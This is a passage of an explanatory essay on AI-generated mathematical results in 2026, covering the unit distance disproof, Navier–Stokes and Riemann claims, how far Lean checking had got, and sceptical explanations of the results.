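Small original results followed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from another part of algebraic geometry. In spring 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's own probabilistic approach. The model took a different route and solved it in less than a page, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems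 spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

### Points at distance one

If nine dots are drawn in a straight row on a sheet of paper, with neighbors exactly an inch apart, 8 pairs are at that distance. A three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. In 1946 Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of such pairs grows as the number of dots, n, increases.

In a large grid of n dots spaced one inch apart, almost every dot has four partners one inch away, which makes about 2n pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of an inch, a dot has partners five places along its row or column, and also three places in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives it 12 partners and the grid about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/65 of an inch gives 36 partners and about 18n pairs, as long as the grid is much more than 65 places wide.

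The factors of 65 are 5 and 13, primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime of this kind triples the number of partners but also requires a bigger grid. Since the primes keep getting larger, the gain diminishes. Erdős's best grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and the fraction in the exponent slowly shrinks to zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts agreed.

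In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

Each dot in the grid corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The dot three places across and four up is 3 + 4i. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a point at distance 1 from the origin. So the partners come from primes that split in this way.

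The model replaced the Gaussian integers with number systems called algebraic number fields, in which primes can split into more factors. The integers of such a system form a grid in many dimensions, and the proof projects part of that grid onto the plane.

To do this, the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at every step, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, points out that an obvious alternative, taking larger and larger pieces of one richer system's grid, only leads back to Erdős's bound.

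Some made-up numbers show why this helps. Suppose each step doubles each dot's partners and multiplies the number of dots by 1,000. After d steps, there are n = 1,000^d dots, and each has 2^d partners, or about n^0.1. If the multiplier for the dots grew from step to step, as it does with the primes in Erdős's grid, the exponent would shrink towards zero again.

The multiplier stays under control only if the integers don't thin out as the systems get richer. The root discriminant measures this thinning. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, 2026) explains that the number of pairs falls as the root discriminant rises. The model therefore used an infinite tower of number fields whose root discriminants stay bounded. Number theorists had known about such towers for decades.

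The model's proof gave no value for δ. Sawin soon improved the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. With that exponent, doubling the number of dots multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02, whereas with Erdős's grids the factor approaches 2. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), would allow a factor of 2.52, so nobody yet knows the true rate.

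This proof has been checked unusually thoroughly. The nine mathematicians verified it before the announcement and published a shorter and more general version. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a project on translating mathematics into Lean, then produced a machine-checked version. That version has 14,831 lines of code and assumes two older theorems about number fields without proving them.

### What the mathematicians made of it

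Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, "without any hesitation". He had at first mistakenly thought that the model had proved Erdős right, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved the next morning. He argued that a disproof can come from patience and trial and error, but a proof would have needed deep insight.

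Bloom listed what a person would have needed to find the construction: plenty of time, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving Erdős's grid into other number fields, and a good knowledge of a specialized part of number theory. Few people met all four conditions, but the model did. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. It showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but it supplied no new geometric tools.

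Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the experts who read the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. She also noticed that the model hadn't credited very similar ideas in the literature.

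### A counterexample and a swarm

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes the space around each point. The conjecture stated that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map never sends two points to the same place. The counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place.

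Anyone with a computer can confirm this by multiplying out the formulas and plugging in the three points, and a Lean check was ready by the next morning. It is harder to say how much of the work the model did. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge, and that Alpöge didn't respond to questions. Mathew wanted an explanation as well as a correct example, saying that one can check the example, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

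OpenAI published a 166-page proof. Seven weeks earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in machine-checked proofs at Imperial College London, had told Roytburg that AI couldn't yet write a delicate 150-page proof.

OpenAI's proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that become infinite in a finite time. The proof gives an example in which it does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents, which were copies of an unreleased model working together, found it. They took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. GPT-6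 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working towards the same goal for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. In August they had a breakthrough on the related Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that rumours of solved Millennium problems inspired it to start on 1 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after news of his work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions, and says he got no answer.

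Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts, models or proof, but he acknowledged that the methods were similar. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, traces the method to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with their result on the Euler equations.

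Mathematicians have learned little from the proof so far. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it was very difficult (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

### What Lean does and doesn't check

Lean confirms that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, and that the code follows the argument in the accompanying paper.

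In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not follow the paper. In one example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the code for one of the paper's lemmas proves a weaker estimate than the lemma states. The code can still be a valid proof if the weaker estimate is enough for the steps that use it, but then it provides no evidence for the paper's stronger estimate.

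Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the proof written for mathematicians to read might contain a mistake, even though they can trust the other one, which they can hardly read.

### Hundreds of results in a day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of results. It had given its model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

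Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the theorems in the code matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

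One of the strongest results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all its zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis states that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver at the edges of this range. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry none lies below 1/8. This limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced. The number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would lower this to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these bounds are roughly 10^14 and 10^8.

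The zeta result has a Lean proof, and people can easily check its statement, which is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Support for other results is much weaker. A proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed those results. Another manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, also a Millennium problem. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report of 28 November, describes this proof as still unchecked. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose research the proof simplified, didn't know whether anyone understood it.

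### Needles, logic puzzles and a withheld proof

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, about how waves even out when averaged over time. The proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture grew out of a 1917 puzzle about the smallest area needed to turn a needle around, as Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) explains. OpenAI published the manuscript for others to examine.

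In another result, the model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas made of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with at most three variables. The problem is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. With 100 variables there are about 1.27 × 10^30 combinations. Some methods avoid trying them all, but according to the hypothesis, the time they take in the worst case must still grow exponentially with the number of variables. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than that, and the algorithm also counts the solutions.

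Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the paper does, but that this is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are organizing a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they wrote that nobody should take their participation as a certification. If the disproof is correct, it also undermines the lower bounds for transformers that assume the strong form of the hypothesis.

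Anthropic published its own disproof within hours. The company says an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October, the same day OpenAI's model did, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. This is part of another Millennium problem, which also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap". Hardly anyone has seen the 1,147-page proof, which a committee of five physicists is keeping private until they are convinced it is correct.

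### Riemann, and where the checking stands

On 20 November Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several different checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. On the same day Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

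Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This 1979 conjecture is the counterpart for algebraic formulas of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On 24 November OpenAI added nine papers. One claims to determine exactly how fast the work of multiplying large matrices must grow with their size, and another claims to beat the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for analysing signals, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

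The table shows how far the checking had got by the end of November 2026.

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Checked by mathematicians and, given two older theorems, in Lean |
| Jacobian counterexample | Checked in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean proof probably sound; the argument in the paper is in dispute |
| Zeros of the zeta function above 7/8 | Checked in Lean, with an independent rerun |
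| Special case of the Hodge conjecture | Unchecked |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | Published, with no independent confirmation reported |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean proofs from two companies; expert review under way |
| Yang–Mills | Unseen outside a small committee |
| Riemann hypothesis | Accepted by several proof-checking programs; no readable account |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's proof accepted by three checking programs; no human review reported |
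| Matrix multiplication, Fourier transform | Main claims in Lean; no independent review reported |

Machine checking has improved quickly. In early September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Some of the unchecked results may therefore be checked soon.

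### Explaining the results away

The best-supported skeptical interpretation is that models apply known tools in new places. This fits the unit distance disproof well, and also the Navier–Stokes work, which used an approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It only partly fits the zeta result, because that paper contains a new sieve (a method for filtering numbers), although the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

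However, "known tools" can mean whole procedures or single steps. If the model had stored Erdős's construction as a procedure with a slot for the number system, it could have inserted a richer system, but Sawin's remark shows that this leads back to the old bound. The model also had to change what grows from step to step and use a theorem from a distant field to control the new construction. This fits a model that combines steps and chooses them well. Most published mathematics also combines known tools, so doing so doesn't distinguish models from most mathematicians.

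Brute-force search, another suggested explanation, can't account for all of these results. It is most plausible for counterexamples, since a program can test each candidate, and it may explain a good deal of the Jacobian result. But only 21% of the October problems ended in a counterexample, and blind search is hopeless for long proofs. If a proof takes 100 steps and each offers ten plausible choices, there are 10^100 possible sequences, while the whole Navier–Stokes swarm wrote about 10^11 tokens. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. The models clearly try many things, but they must also be good at choosing which things to try.

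Gowers proposed measuring what is left after such a search by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. By this measure, a proof can be long but easy if an expert would know what to do at almost every point. He suspects that models have an advantage on some kinds of problem because they know the whole literature and can spend effort on ideas that look unlikely to work.

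Companies also choose which successes to announce. OpenAI reported results on about 9% of its 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to about 6%. It published prompts for only ten, and the advisory group it consults on mathematics has asked companies to disclose how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Selection applies to every result here and matters a great deal for judging how reliable the models are. But it can't explain a correct proof, because a model can't guess 166 pages of valid argument the way it can guess the answer to an AIME problem.

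The amount of human steering varies by case. People chose all the problems, and choosing well is a large part of research. Beyond that, steering could account for much of the Riemann and Jacobian results, because Alpöge is an expert and the reports don't say how he and the models divided the work. It explains much less of the October manuscripts or the unit distance disproof, which came from a plain question to a general-purpose model. Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for this, since no external expert saw even the unit distance model's full chain of thought.

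Borrowing from unpublished human work is a serious possibility only for Navier–Stokes, and perhaps for Riemann. Even if OpenAI's model never saw Buckmaster's drafts, the rumour that the problem had been solved helped, because it gave the company a reason to start its swarm and put in an enormous effort. Masullo had shared his work on Riemann with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but nothing in the reports connects it with Claude. Nobody has pointed to a human disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that the models could have borrowed, and most experts believed the hypothesis was true.

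No single reading explains every result, but together they explain Navier–Stokes and the Jacobian counterexample fairly well. The unit distance disproof and the machine-checked October proofs are harder to explain away, because only the reading about known tools applies to them, and that reading requires conceding the most.

### How the predictions fared

The ten Erdős problems of 2025 were consistent with the claim that models only have stored answers, but the unit distance disproof refutes it. Stored procedures might explain some of the October results, but they don't explain the unit distance construction. Most of the results are what one would expect from a model that combines known steps in new ways.

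Ruthenis forecast that reports of innovations by AI would prove misleading or cherry-picked. He was right about October 2025 but wrong about 2026. He had made an exception for mathematics, but he listed a model doing well on the Millennium problems among the things that might change his mind. By the end of November 2026, AI had played a large part in machine-checked solutions to two of the six that were open when he wrote, which comes close to the evidence he asked for.

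His underlying argument has held up better. He doubted that training on checkable answers would teach models which conjectures are worth making. In July Buzzard still called machines "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions, and found the questions they asked boring, obviously true or obviously false. All the results above answer questions that people had posed. The rejected papers on AI research, where the agents also had no answer key, support his argument too.

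Lunt expected that even at the end of 2027 models would produce important breakthroughs only by accident. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the unit distance model lucky because it had found a case where the experts had missed something simple, but he added that such cases might not be rare. Hundreds of results from one list of problems also don't look like accidents.

Events also moved faster than some people who weren't sceptics had expected. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

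### A new proof or a new concept?

Andrew Wiles needed new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and other mathematicians have since used them. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at Axiom Math, told Physics World in May 2026 that building theories of this kind was "completely out of reach" for models.

The sieve in the zeta paper is new, and four other papers in the same release cite that paper. Root.cz reports that many of the November results in computer science share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), and takes this as a sign that AI is now creating general tools as well as solving single problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in response to the results that for the first time he felt a proof that P ≠ NP might not be far off.

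The shared framework is more than a single proof, but it is too early to call it a new concept. Mathematicians judge a concept by whether it keeps appearing and helps with problems it wasn't made for, and they had known about this one for only a few days. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

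The Riemann proof may still contain something new. In March Tao said that such a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Proof-checking programs can't distinguish between the two, and nobody has yet read enough of the 17 million lines to say which one Alpöge and Claude found.
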